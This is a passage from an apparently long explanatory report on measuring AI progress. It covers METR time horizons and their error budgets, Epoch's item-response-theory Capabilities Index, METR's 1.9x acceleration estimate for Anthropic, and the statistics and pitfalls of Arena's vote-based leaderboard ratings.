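The splines predicted the results of left-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from roughly the GPT-4 period. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the splines and the straight line nearly coincided, so using splines changes the earlier part of the trend more than the current estimates.

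Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with ability scores from their model, which measure how well each AI does across all the tasks without converting the result into human time. After they chose a zero and a step size for the scores, the scores matched METR's frontier horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own spline did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on METR's tasks than of the length of task a model can complete.

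The hours are still meaningful, since human time predicts AI success well across the suite. But the match depends on the relationship being roughly linear, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for it to stay that way for tasks longer than a day, where it could flatten again or steepen. The November suite reaches further into that range, and Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of diagnostics for its time horizons.

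Nguyen and Fithian set out five conditions for a valid horizon but test only the last two, which are that human time predicts difficulty and that equal steps in human time mean the same thing across the whole range. They assume the other three: that the tasks represent real work, that a single scale of difficulty is enough, and that the human times are accurate and mean the same thing for every task. The third assumption is generous, since 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

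On other kinds of work, human effort may not predict AI success at all. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of priced freelance software jobs. Longer jobs should usually pay more, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, according to METR's January note. The note's author says he still doesn't know why.

There are at least two possible explanations. Price may be a poor guide to hours, because a client may pay extra for an urgent or important repair that takes little time. Or hours may be a poor guide to how hard these jobs are for AI, in which case a time horizon for them would mean little. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would help distinguish between these explanations.

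Other studies have found results similar to SWE-Lancer's. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a weak relationship between human time and AI success in video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Evaluators should check this relationship before fitting the curve for a new kind of work, because the formula can produce a time horizon even when the relationship is weak.

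### An error budget for one horizon

An error budget combines the separate uncertainties into a single range. Errors in a time horizon multiply, so they are easiest to combine as natural logarithms. The choice of tasks often changes the horizon by a factor of two in either direction at 95% confidence. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation is ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.35. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is the effect of one standard deviation in the difference between people, so its logarithm, 0.83, is already a standard deviation.

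If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

√(0.35² + 0.83²) ≈ 0.91

Multiplying the unrounded result by 1.96 and reversing the logarithm gives a factor of about 5.9 in either direction.

| Source of uncertainty | Logarithmic standard deviation | Variance | Factor at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 0.35 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| Difference between people | 0.83 | 0.69 | 5.1 |
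| Both | 0.91 | 0.82 | 5.9 |

A 12-hour horizon would then have a range of about 2 to 71 hours, a factor of 5.9 in each direction. Differences between people account for 85% of the variance, so adding tasks would barely narrow the range. Adding a standard deviation of 0.2 for the choice of curve would raise the factor only to about 6.2. For Opus 4.6, a factor of two understates the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, since the top of METR's interval was 5.5 times its estimate.

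Whether the larger item belongs in the budget depends on what the horizon is meant to measure. It would be wrong to include it as ordinary sampling error, because METR timed many people and their individual differences mostly average out. If 30 tasks near the horizon each had times from three different people, a standard deviation of 0.83 per person would shrink to about 0.09 for the group, a factor of only 1.2 at 95%. The horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 only if the whole group were that much faster or slower than the people whose hours it is supposed to represent.

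For a claim about METR's contractors, that difference is zero by definition, and the error budget returns to roughly a factor of two plus the errors in measuring their times. For a claim about professional programmers in general, the difference is uncertain because nobody knows how METR's group compares with the profession. For a claim about one company's staff, it is a conversion factor that the company could measure by timing some of them on the same tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* likewise treats its horizons as summaries that depend on the chosen human baseline and kind of task, rather than as universal constants of the models.

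So most of the factor of 5.9 reflects a choice of standard, and METR can deal with it by stating whose hours it means. This choice has almost no effect on a comparison between two models on the same tasks, because it multiplies both horizons by about the same amount. However, the estimates of how long METR's contractors would need for the longest tasks can be factually wrong. If they are all too high or all too low, the horizon is wrong even by METR's own standard.

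## Scales built from benchmark results alone

Evaluators can also build a scale without timing anyone. When many AI models take overlapping sets of tests, evaluators can use the scores to estimate both how hard each test is and how capable each model is. This method is called item response theory, and education researchers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI uses it to combine dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index.

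The resulting unit has no meaning outside the index, which makes scores harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian contrast this with METR's approach, which expresses ability in human time, much as the Lexile framework ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts. Epoch gives up that kind of link so that it can combine many benchmarks.

### From one parameter to two

The simplest model of this kind is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item (a question or task) a difficulty *d*. The probability of success is

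*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *d*))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, and the logistic curve described earlier turns it into a probability. The unit is the logit, which is an increase of one in the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose that, on the Rasch model's scale, AI model A has an ability of 1 and AI model B has an ability of 0. On an easy item with a difficulty of −1, A succeeds 88% of the time and B 73%. On a hard item with a difficulty of 1, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 27%. A's lead in percentage points differs between the two items, but its odds of success are 2.7 times B's on both. If the Rasch model is right, this ratio is the same for every item, so the Rasch model can place AI models that took different tests on one scale.

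The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. Real items differ in this respect, so the two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, or slope, *a*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*a*(θ − *d*))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty on its index, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, the set of machine learning problems mentioned earlier, and 0.21 for the ARC-AGI puzzles. The middle two rows below are Epoch's, and the other two come from applying its formula to the rounded slopes.

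| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

Weak models score higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while strong models score higher on ARC-AGI, so neither benchmark is harder for every model. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating two models near 145 but nearly useless for separating models at 120 and 125, whose expected scores are about 0.5% and 1.4%.

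Here each benchmark has its own slope, which is the same for all AI models, so the model with the higher ability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. This is a strong assumption about AI systems that specialize. METR's formula instead gives each model its own slope, which allows the curves of two models to cross.

### Why the zero and the step size need anchors

Test results can't determine where this scale starts or how large its steps are. Adding a constant *c* to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by *k* makes the gaps *k* times larger, but dividing every slope by *k* cancels this out:

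(*a*/*k*) × [(*k*θ + *c*) − (*kd* + *c*)] = *a*(θ − *d*)

For example, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If *k* is 20 and *c* is 130, the ability becomes 150, the difficulty 130 and the slope 0.05. The slope times the gap is still 1, so the chance is still 73%. Both sets of numbers make the same prediction for every model and item, so collecting more results would not favour either. (In the Rasch model, where every slope is 1, only the shift is free.)

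Someone therefore has to set the zero and the step size by convention. Epoch does this in two stages. First, while its program fits the data, Epoch requires the benchmark difficulties to add up to 0 and the slopes to multiply to 1. This fixes the scale, but the zero depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. If three benchmarks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and Epoch adds a fourth at 4, the average difficulty becomes 1. Every difficulty and every model's ability must then drop by 1 to bring the average back to 0, even though the models' performance hasn't changed.

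In the second stage, Epoch shifts and stretches the results so that two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. Because these two scores are fixed, adding a hard benchmark no longer moves every score down.

### Linking two scales

Evaluators can use the same arithmetic to connect two scales that share some models. Suppose two models score 0 and 1 on one scale, and 130 and 150 on another. If both scales measure the same ability, they can differ only by a shift and a stretch, so a straight line *y* = *mx* + *c* connects them:

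- *m* = (150 − 130) / (1 − 0) = 20
- *c* = 130 − 20 × 0 = 130

The line is *y* = 20*x* + 130. A third model that scores 1.5 on the first scale gets 20 × 1.5 + 130 = 160 on the second, even if it hasn't taken the second set of tests. Benchmark difficulties convert in the same way, but slopes are divided by 20, so a slope of 1.6 becomes 0.08.

A straight line always passes exactly through two points, so checking the link requires at least a third shared model. If that model scores 0.5 on the first scale, it should score about 140 on the second. If it scores 146 instead, either the scores are noisy or the two sets of tests measure somewhat different abilities.

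Errors in the anchors also have a larger effect on models farther from them. If the upper anchor's position on the first scale should have been 0.9 instead of 1, the model at 1.5 would convert to 163.3 instead of 160. If it should have been 1.1, the result would be 157.3. For a model at 3, the same two errors would give 196.7 and 184.5, a gap twice as wide.

Epoch's uncertainty interval for a new model describes the model's position relative to the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch's program generates thousands of plausible sets of abilities and converts each one separately, so that the anchors always score 130 and 150. The anchors therefore have no interval, and uncertainty about the distance between them appears in the other models' intervals.

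### How Epoch calculates its index

Epoch AI earlier described the inputs as 1,123 evaluations of 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Its *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41 and cites the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for further technical details. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of DeepMind's safety researchers worked on it with Epoch.

The scores come from Epoch's own tests, from benchmark creators and from AI developers. Every benchmark needs a score between 0 and 1, which rules out ratings based on head-to-head votes, such as those from WebDev Arena. Epoch also includes old benchmarks that current models have saturated, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that including them extends the index to older models.

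The old benchmarks are linked to the new ones by a chain of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. In a table that covers three of the benchmarks, Llama 2-13B has a score on GSM8K (34%) but not on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, while GPT-5 has a score on OTIS Mock AIME (87%) but not on GSM8K. The original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so it helps connect them. If an old and a new benchmark had no model in common and no chain of overlaps between them, the data could not be used to estimate how much harder the new one was.

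The index uses the two-parameter formula, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the index, and *D* and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Actual scores scatter around the expected score. Epoch AI allows a different amount of scatter for each benchmark and reduces it near 0% and 100%, where there is less room for scores to vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

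A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. This is sensible because a score of 0% on a very hard benchmark doesn't show how far the model's ability is below the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch used to calculate its intervals with the bootstrap, but now uses a Bayesian model. The Bayesian model starts from a wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty, then uses the benchmark results to estimate which values are more plausible. Epoch publishes the average of those values, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the AI model's capability if the assumptions are right. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change because the new uncertainty estimates are better justified and because the method allows direct comparisons between AI models.

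The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing budgets, so it doesn't automatically give newer or larger models higher scores. However, it handles all missing results the same way, so it can't correct for the bias that arises when a company publishes only its best scores. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. Epoch also warns that companies can optimize their models for popular benchmarks, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

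### Turning an index score back into benchmark results

The formula converts an index score into an expected score on a benchmark, given that benchmark's difficulty and slope. In the WeirdML and ARC-AGI table above, an index score of 150 becomes an expected 59% on one benchmark and 72% on the other. These figures are averages for models at that level. Epoch says its published confidence bands cover the average, so an individual model can fall outside them.

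Models with similar index scores often get different results on the same benchmark. In Epoch's table, a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an index score of 146.2 and solved 10% of the private problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. GPT-5 mini at its high setting has a lower index score, 144.1, but solved 20%. On GSM8K, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 66% and Falcon-40B scored 25%, although both have an index score of about 104.

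Small differences in the index can rank two settings of a model in the wrong order. GPT-5 did better at its high setting than at its medium setting on both the competition problems (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%). Yet the high setting has a slightly lower index score in that table, 149.6 against 150, because the index also reflects other benchmarks and perhaps a different selection of them for each setting.

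Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering recover some of this lost detail. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160. For choosing a model for one kind of work, such an index or the relevant benchmarks are more useful than the general score.

### Why old scores change

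Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. If several models do worse than expected on a new benchmark, the program may raise its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty or lower its estimates of those models' capabilities. Either change affects how other models' results are converted into scores.

Changes to an anchor affect the most scores. If new data reduced GPT-5's advantage over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a tenth, GPT-5 would still score 150, but a model at 160 would move up to 163.3 and one at 140 to 141.1, even if neither had new results.

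A model's published score can change between editions of Epoch AI's index. In an older table, OpenAI's o3 scored 144.1 at its medium setting and 144.3 at its high setting. A later table gives it 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5 that excludes both earlier values. Part of the increase may come from combining the settings into a single entry. The score for o1-mini hardly changed, from 136.8 at its high setting to 136.6. Comparing a new model with a score from an old table could therefore introduce an error of about three points, roughly the frontier's progress in two and a half months at Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year. Using scores from the same edition avoids this error.

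### "1.9 times faster" at Anthropic

METR used such a scale in its report of 5 November 2026, which followed an 11-week investigation into how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. The scale was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR described this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year.

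*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's broader, more cautious conclusion that progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's index may measure a different mix of abilities from Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's.

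The ratio between two rates stays the same if the scale's zero or step size changes, but it depends on whether equal steps mean the same thing all along the scale. In the first row of invented scores below, a company gains 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. The second row shifts and shrinks the scale, and the last two rescale it unevenly. All four rows keep the models in the same order.

| Scale | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2026 | Ratio of yearly gains |
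|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score *y* | 130 | 140 | 159 | 1.9 |
| (*y* − 130) / 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| √(*y* − 120) | 3.16 | 4.47 | 6.24 | 1.4 |
| 2^((*y* − 130)/10) | 1 | 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Benchmark results can't show which of these scales is right. The Rasch model, for instance, makes the same predictions if the chance of success is written as *A*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* is *e*^θ and *B* is *e*^*d*. But when ability rises from 0 to 1 to 2.9 on the θ scale, the second gain is 1.9 times the first, while on the *A* scale the same abilities are 1, 2.7 and 18.2, and the second gain is 9 times the first.

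Epoch AI says that its scale is linear, and that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true in the sense that, if the fitted formula is right, each point changes the log odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. Lewis objects that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, and compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. His objection is convincing against the claim that Anthropic's models became more capable in general at 1.9 times the old rate, but less so against the narrower claim about log odds on the tests in the index.

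Anthropic's past scores also limit how much the scale can reasonably bend. If its models improved in a straight line on the index before October 2025, a scale that bends sharply in that range would make the trend curved. But the scores since then lie above that range, and past progress can't show whether a point there represents as much progress as a point lower on the scale. If each new point represented only two-thirds as much progress as an old one, the acceleration factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3, the low end of METR's range. The acceleration would disappear if a new point represented about half as much progress as an old one.

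An error in a benchmark's slope could produce a distortion of this size. Suppose a model's score on a hard benchmark rises from 20% to 80%. If the true slope is 0.15, this is a gain of 18.5 index points, but if the program has estimated the slope at 0.1, it will calculate a gain of 27.7 points, about 50% more. Slopes are hardest to estimate for the most difficult benchmarks, because only the few strongest models score well above zero on them.

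The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, it was about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models and rose to 1.9 with recent internal models included. He accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. *Over eight months of progress in two* had already raised the question of whether the Mythos result on Anthropic's own scores was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

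A one-off jump and a faster trend can look the same for a year. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a one-off jump of 13.5 points would bring that year's gain to 28.5 points, or 1.9 times the old rate. If progress then returned to the old rate, the two-year average would be only 1.45 times that rate. Further gains by internal models after Mythos are evidence against a one-off jump, but outsiders can't test those models.

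Mixing training dates with release dates could also distort the result. The Indian Express dates three unreleased models by when their training runs finished, between July and October. If the trend dates older models by their public release, and release typically comes three months after training, the recent period is three months too short. A gain that seems to have taken 12 months would have taken 15 when measured by release dates, and the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5.

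The rest of the field may not have sped up in the same way. Epoch finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. Epoch's index and Anthropic's could both be right if Anthropic is improving faster than the industry's frontier, if its unreleased models are ahead of public ones, or if its index gives more weight to the skills that have improved most.

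Public evidence is better for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on Epoch's index in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's time horizon in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several possible trends to four measures and compares how well each trend predicts results left out of the fit. Three of the measures show strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

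Lewis warns against treating the index and the horizon as independent evidence. Researchers write benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so a change in the kinds of tests they write could make both measures rise faster at the same time.

METR's 95% interval doesn't account for all these choices. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more across the methods METR examined than the interval suggests. METR also relied on interviews, surveys and internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some acceleration seems likely, because only a large distortion of the scale would remove it. The figure of 1.9 is much less certain, and it doesn't measure how much time Anthropic's researchers saved or how soon the next model will come out.

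Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling method for another measure, called MCI, in an appendix to METR's update of 20 November. Any claim about the rate of progress on MCI would likewise need to be tested by checking which models, tasks or constraints set its zero and step size, and whether the ratio would hold if the scale were bent by a plausible amount.

### Checking the questions

An index is only as good as its questions. Item response theory lets evaluators find faulty ones, because strong models should pass a good question more often than weak models do. Suppose the pass rates for four groups of models, from weakest to strongest, are 20%, 40%, 65% and 90% on one question, and 30%, 25%, 15% and 5% on another. The second question probably has a wrong answer in its key, or an ambiguity that affects only the stronger models' answers. In an audit, experts would check it by hand,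 because pass rates alone don't show what is wrong with it.

Epoch's method can't do this by itself, because it uses the total score on each benchmark. It also requires every slope to be positive, so a benchmark on which better models did worse would show a very shallow slope or a lot of noise instead of a negative slope that would reveal the problem.

Wrong answer keys also limit how high a model can score. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 90%. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the formula would convert that uncorrected score to a capability only 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty.

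An adaptive test chooses each question according to how the model did on the previous ones, so strong models get harder questions. Weak and strong models may both answer about half of their questions correctly, so evaluators can distinguish them only by the difficulty of those questions. When evaluators replace the question pool, they have to put the new questions' difficulties on the old scale, which they can do by running several models on both pools.

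With more than two shared models, evaluators can see when the link fails. Suppose four models score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with the old pool, and 130, 141, 149 and 161 with the new one. The best-fitting line, *y* = 20.2*x* + 130.1, comes within 1.3 points of all four new scores. If a fifth model scored 2 with the old pool but only 150 with the new one, where the line predicts 170.5, it might have seen the old questions during training. Including that model when fitting the line would distort the scale for every other model. The shared models should also cover the range of abilities in which evaluators want to compare new models, because errors in the link grow outside that range, just as errors in Epoch's anchors grow with distance.

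The questions in a translated test may not be equally difficult in both languages. Evaluators can check this by estimating the difficulties separately for each language and comparing them. Suppose four questions have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 in English, and −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 4 in another language when the models' abilities are held at their English values. The first three questions are harder by 0.5 in the second language, most likely because the models are weaker in it. The fourth is harder by 2, so the extra 1.5 is specific to that question. Its translation may be poor, or the question may depend on a pun or on local knowledge.

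This reasoning assumes that most of the questions kept their relative difficulty. If half of them had moved by 0.5 and half by 2, two explanations would fit the results equally well: the models are slightly weaker and half the questions got harder, or the models are much weaker and the other half got easier. Bilingual experts would then have to decide which questions still ask the same thing. Evaluators can use the same kind of statistical model to distinguish a strict grader from weak work, but they need a similar assumption.

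## Ratings from people's votes

A program can check whether code runs, but a poem or a piece of advice has no correct answer to check against. Evaluators can instead show people answers from two models and ask which they prefer. Each vote compares only two models, so evaluators need a way to combine thousands of votes on different pairs.

Comparing raw win rates would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would win more often. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for this by giving each AI model a strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the probability that a voter prefers A is

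*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B has a strength of 1, voters prefer A 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. This is the Rasch model from the previous section, with an opponent in place of a question. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A leads B by *d* points,

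*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Lead in points | Odds | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 1.09 to 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 174 (one logit) | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

As on the Rasch scale, only the gap between two ratings has meaning. The level is set by convention, so a chatbot's rating of 1,400 can't be compared with a chess player's. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the release of a leaderboard's ranking code, includes a sample calculation that puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124 points and Grok 4 at 1,093. The 31-point lead implies that voters would prefer Gemini about 54% of the time.

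The formula also makes a testable prediction. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, voters should prefer A to C 76% of the time. If they prefer A only 60% of the time, no three ratings can fit all three results.

### How the public arena works

The best-known ratings of this kind come from a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, then draws a new pair. Votes on models whose names the visitor already knows don't count.

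Anyone can vote, so the reference population is whoever visits the site. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of the site's votes from 2023 and 2024. The site identifies voters by internet address, and the most active 1% cast 22% of these votes.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every pair of models includes at least one that is publicly available, and up to 80% of pairs can also include an unreleased one. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena adjusts the chances to protect the leaderboard's integrity and improve the user's experience. It gives less weight to battles involving frequently shown models so that they don't dominate the fit. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

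Arena calculated its confidence intervals with the bootstrap until July 2025, when, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem. The formula gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. In the simplest case, where a model is evenly matched with opponents of known strength, *n* votes without ties give a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, or about 11 points for 1,000 votes and 3.5 for 10,000.

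The leaderboard also shows a range of ranks for each model. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. In the sample calculation, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is second with 1,098 points and an interval from 1,082 to 1,114, so its rank among the ten models listed could be anywhere from second to sixth.

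### Adjusting for style and position

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out, even if its content is no better. LMSYS (2024), the research organization that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control, which covers an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold passages it has. The fitting program adds a term for the difference between the two answers on each feature and estimates how much that difference affects votes.

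Suppose A leads B by 50 points and its answers are typically twice as long. If the program estimates that doubling an answer's length adds 30 points, A's adjusted lead is 20. The program can estimate the effect of length separately because each model's answers vary in length from one request to the next.

The adjustment can remove too much, since a longer answer may be better for explaining more. It can also remove too little, because a model that flatters its users gains votes without using any of the four features. The adjusted rating is better for comparing content, but the unadjusted one is closer to what voters chose. In August 2025, Arena left its search leaderboard unadjusted after noticing that style had different effects there.

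In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into battles between two random models. It found that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the chat. It added a term for each bias when fitting the ratings.

### When the rating moves but the model doesn't

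A model's rating can change because of the other models on the leaderboard. If the leaderboard fixes the average rating, adding a strong model lowers the ratings of the older ones. For example, if two models are rated 1,050 and 950, adding a third that is 300 points stronger than the better one would lower both by 117 points. A hard new benchmark would similarly shift Epoch's scale if two anchor models didn't hold it fixed.

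A change in the mix of requests can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A leads model B by 200 points on coding requests and trails by 100 on everything else. If 20% of requests are about coding, A wins 44% of votes overall and trails by 42 points. If coding's share rises to 50%, A wins 56% and leads by 42.

The requests people send to the arena have changed a great deal. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Arena says that the votes from May 2026 onwards are on longer, harder requests, and that more of these involve coding.

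A retired model stops collecting votes, while models still on the site get votes on new requests. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, and made the second kind more common halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order of all four. They also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Weighting the old votes differently can't fix this, because they don't show how a retired model would do on new requests.

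Voters also change. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of models over time, using only models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose when the researchers compared the same voter at different times, and when they controlled for the kind of request. Among votes that chose one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. It had fallen in 2023, but the site had few votes then.

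Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose while their relative preferences stayed steady. Even so, higher standards can move a rating, depending on how the evaluator treats votes that don't choose a winner. The usual method counts them as half a win for each model. Suppose two-thirds of the voters who choose a winner prefer A:

| Votes that choose no winner | A's score, counting half-wins | A's lead |
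|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 120 points |
| 30% | 62% | 83 points |
| 44% | 59% | 66 points |

The change from 30% to 44% is about as large as the one Chen and colleagues found within pairs during the first seven and a half months of 2024. A's lead would shrink by 17 points even though nobody's preference between A and B had changed. The new votes from May 2026 have the opposite effect, because Arena discards votes in which the user skips the choice. Mixing the new votes with older ones could therefore widen the gaps between models.

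### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also raise its rating by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models the site also ranks.

Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions, and the site measures each with a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per version. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version's score will be about 15 points too high on average.

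| Equal versions tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Adding 15 points to a model's rating raises its expected win rate by only two percentage points, but ratings near the top are close together. In Arena-Rank's sample calculation, 15 extra points would move the ninth-placed model up to fourth.

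Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the first two scores have overlapping intervals, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a 17-point difference unremarkable. But a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

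The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread between versions was arbitrary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation above gives 14 points for that case, which supports LMArena on the effect of luck.

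Picking the best of ten versions would gain 100 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. Voting noise produces far less than that, so voters would have to really like some versions more than others. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is 10, the best of the ten scores will be about 34 points above the average version's true rating. About 27 of those points are a real advantage with voters, and seven are luck.

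New votes gradually reduce the part of the score that came from luck. If the site keeps the old votes, an equal number of new ones halves this excess, and nine times as many reduce it to a tenth. LMArena is therefore right that the bias disappears, but it may last through the first weeks after a release, when a new model gets the most attention. Since September 2025, the site has marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until it collects enough new votes, but it still lets developers test several versions.

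The real advantage remains, and whether it is a problem depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. LMArena says it is good to help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the rating measures only what the site's voters like. It is less convincing if readers treat the rating as a measure of general ability, because a developer can choose the version that best suits those voters. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score.

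Meta's Llama 4 shows how this can mislead readers. Meta entered a version it had customized for human preference. Arena said that it would add the publicly available version and that Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena now removes a model from the leaderboard if it finds that the released version differs from the one it scored before release.

Developers can also train on requests from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their share of arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from arena requests. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on this kind of request without knowing more. It doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters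 because, as LMArena points out, ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once. Publishing every score would be more useful, because readers could then estimate the effect of luck.

### Ratings from human contests

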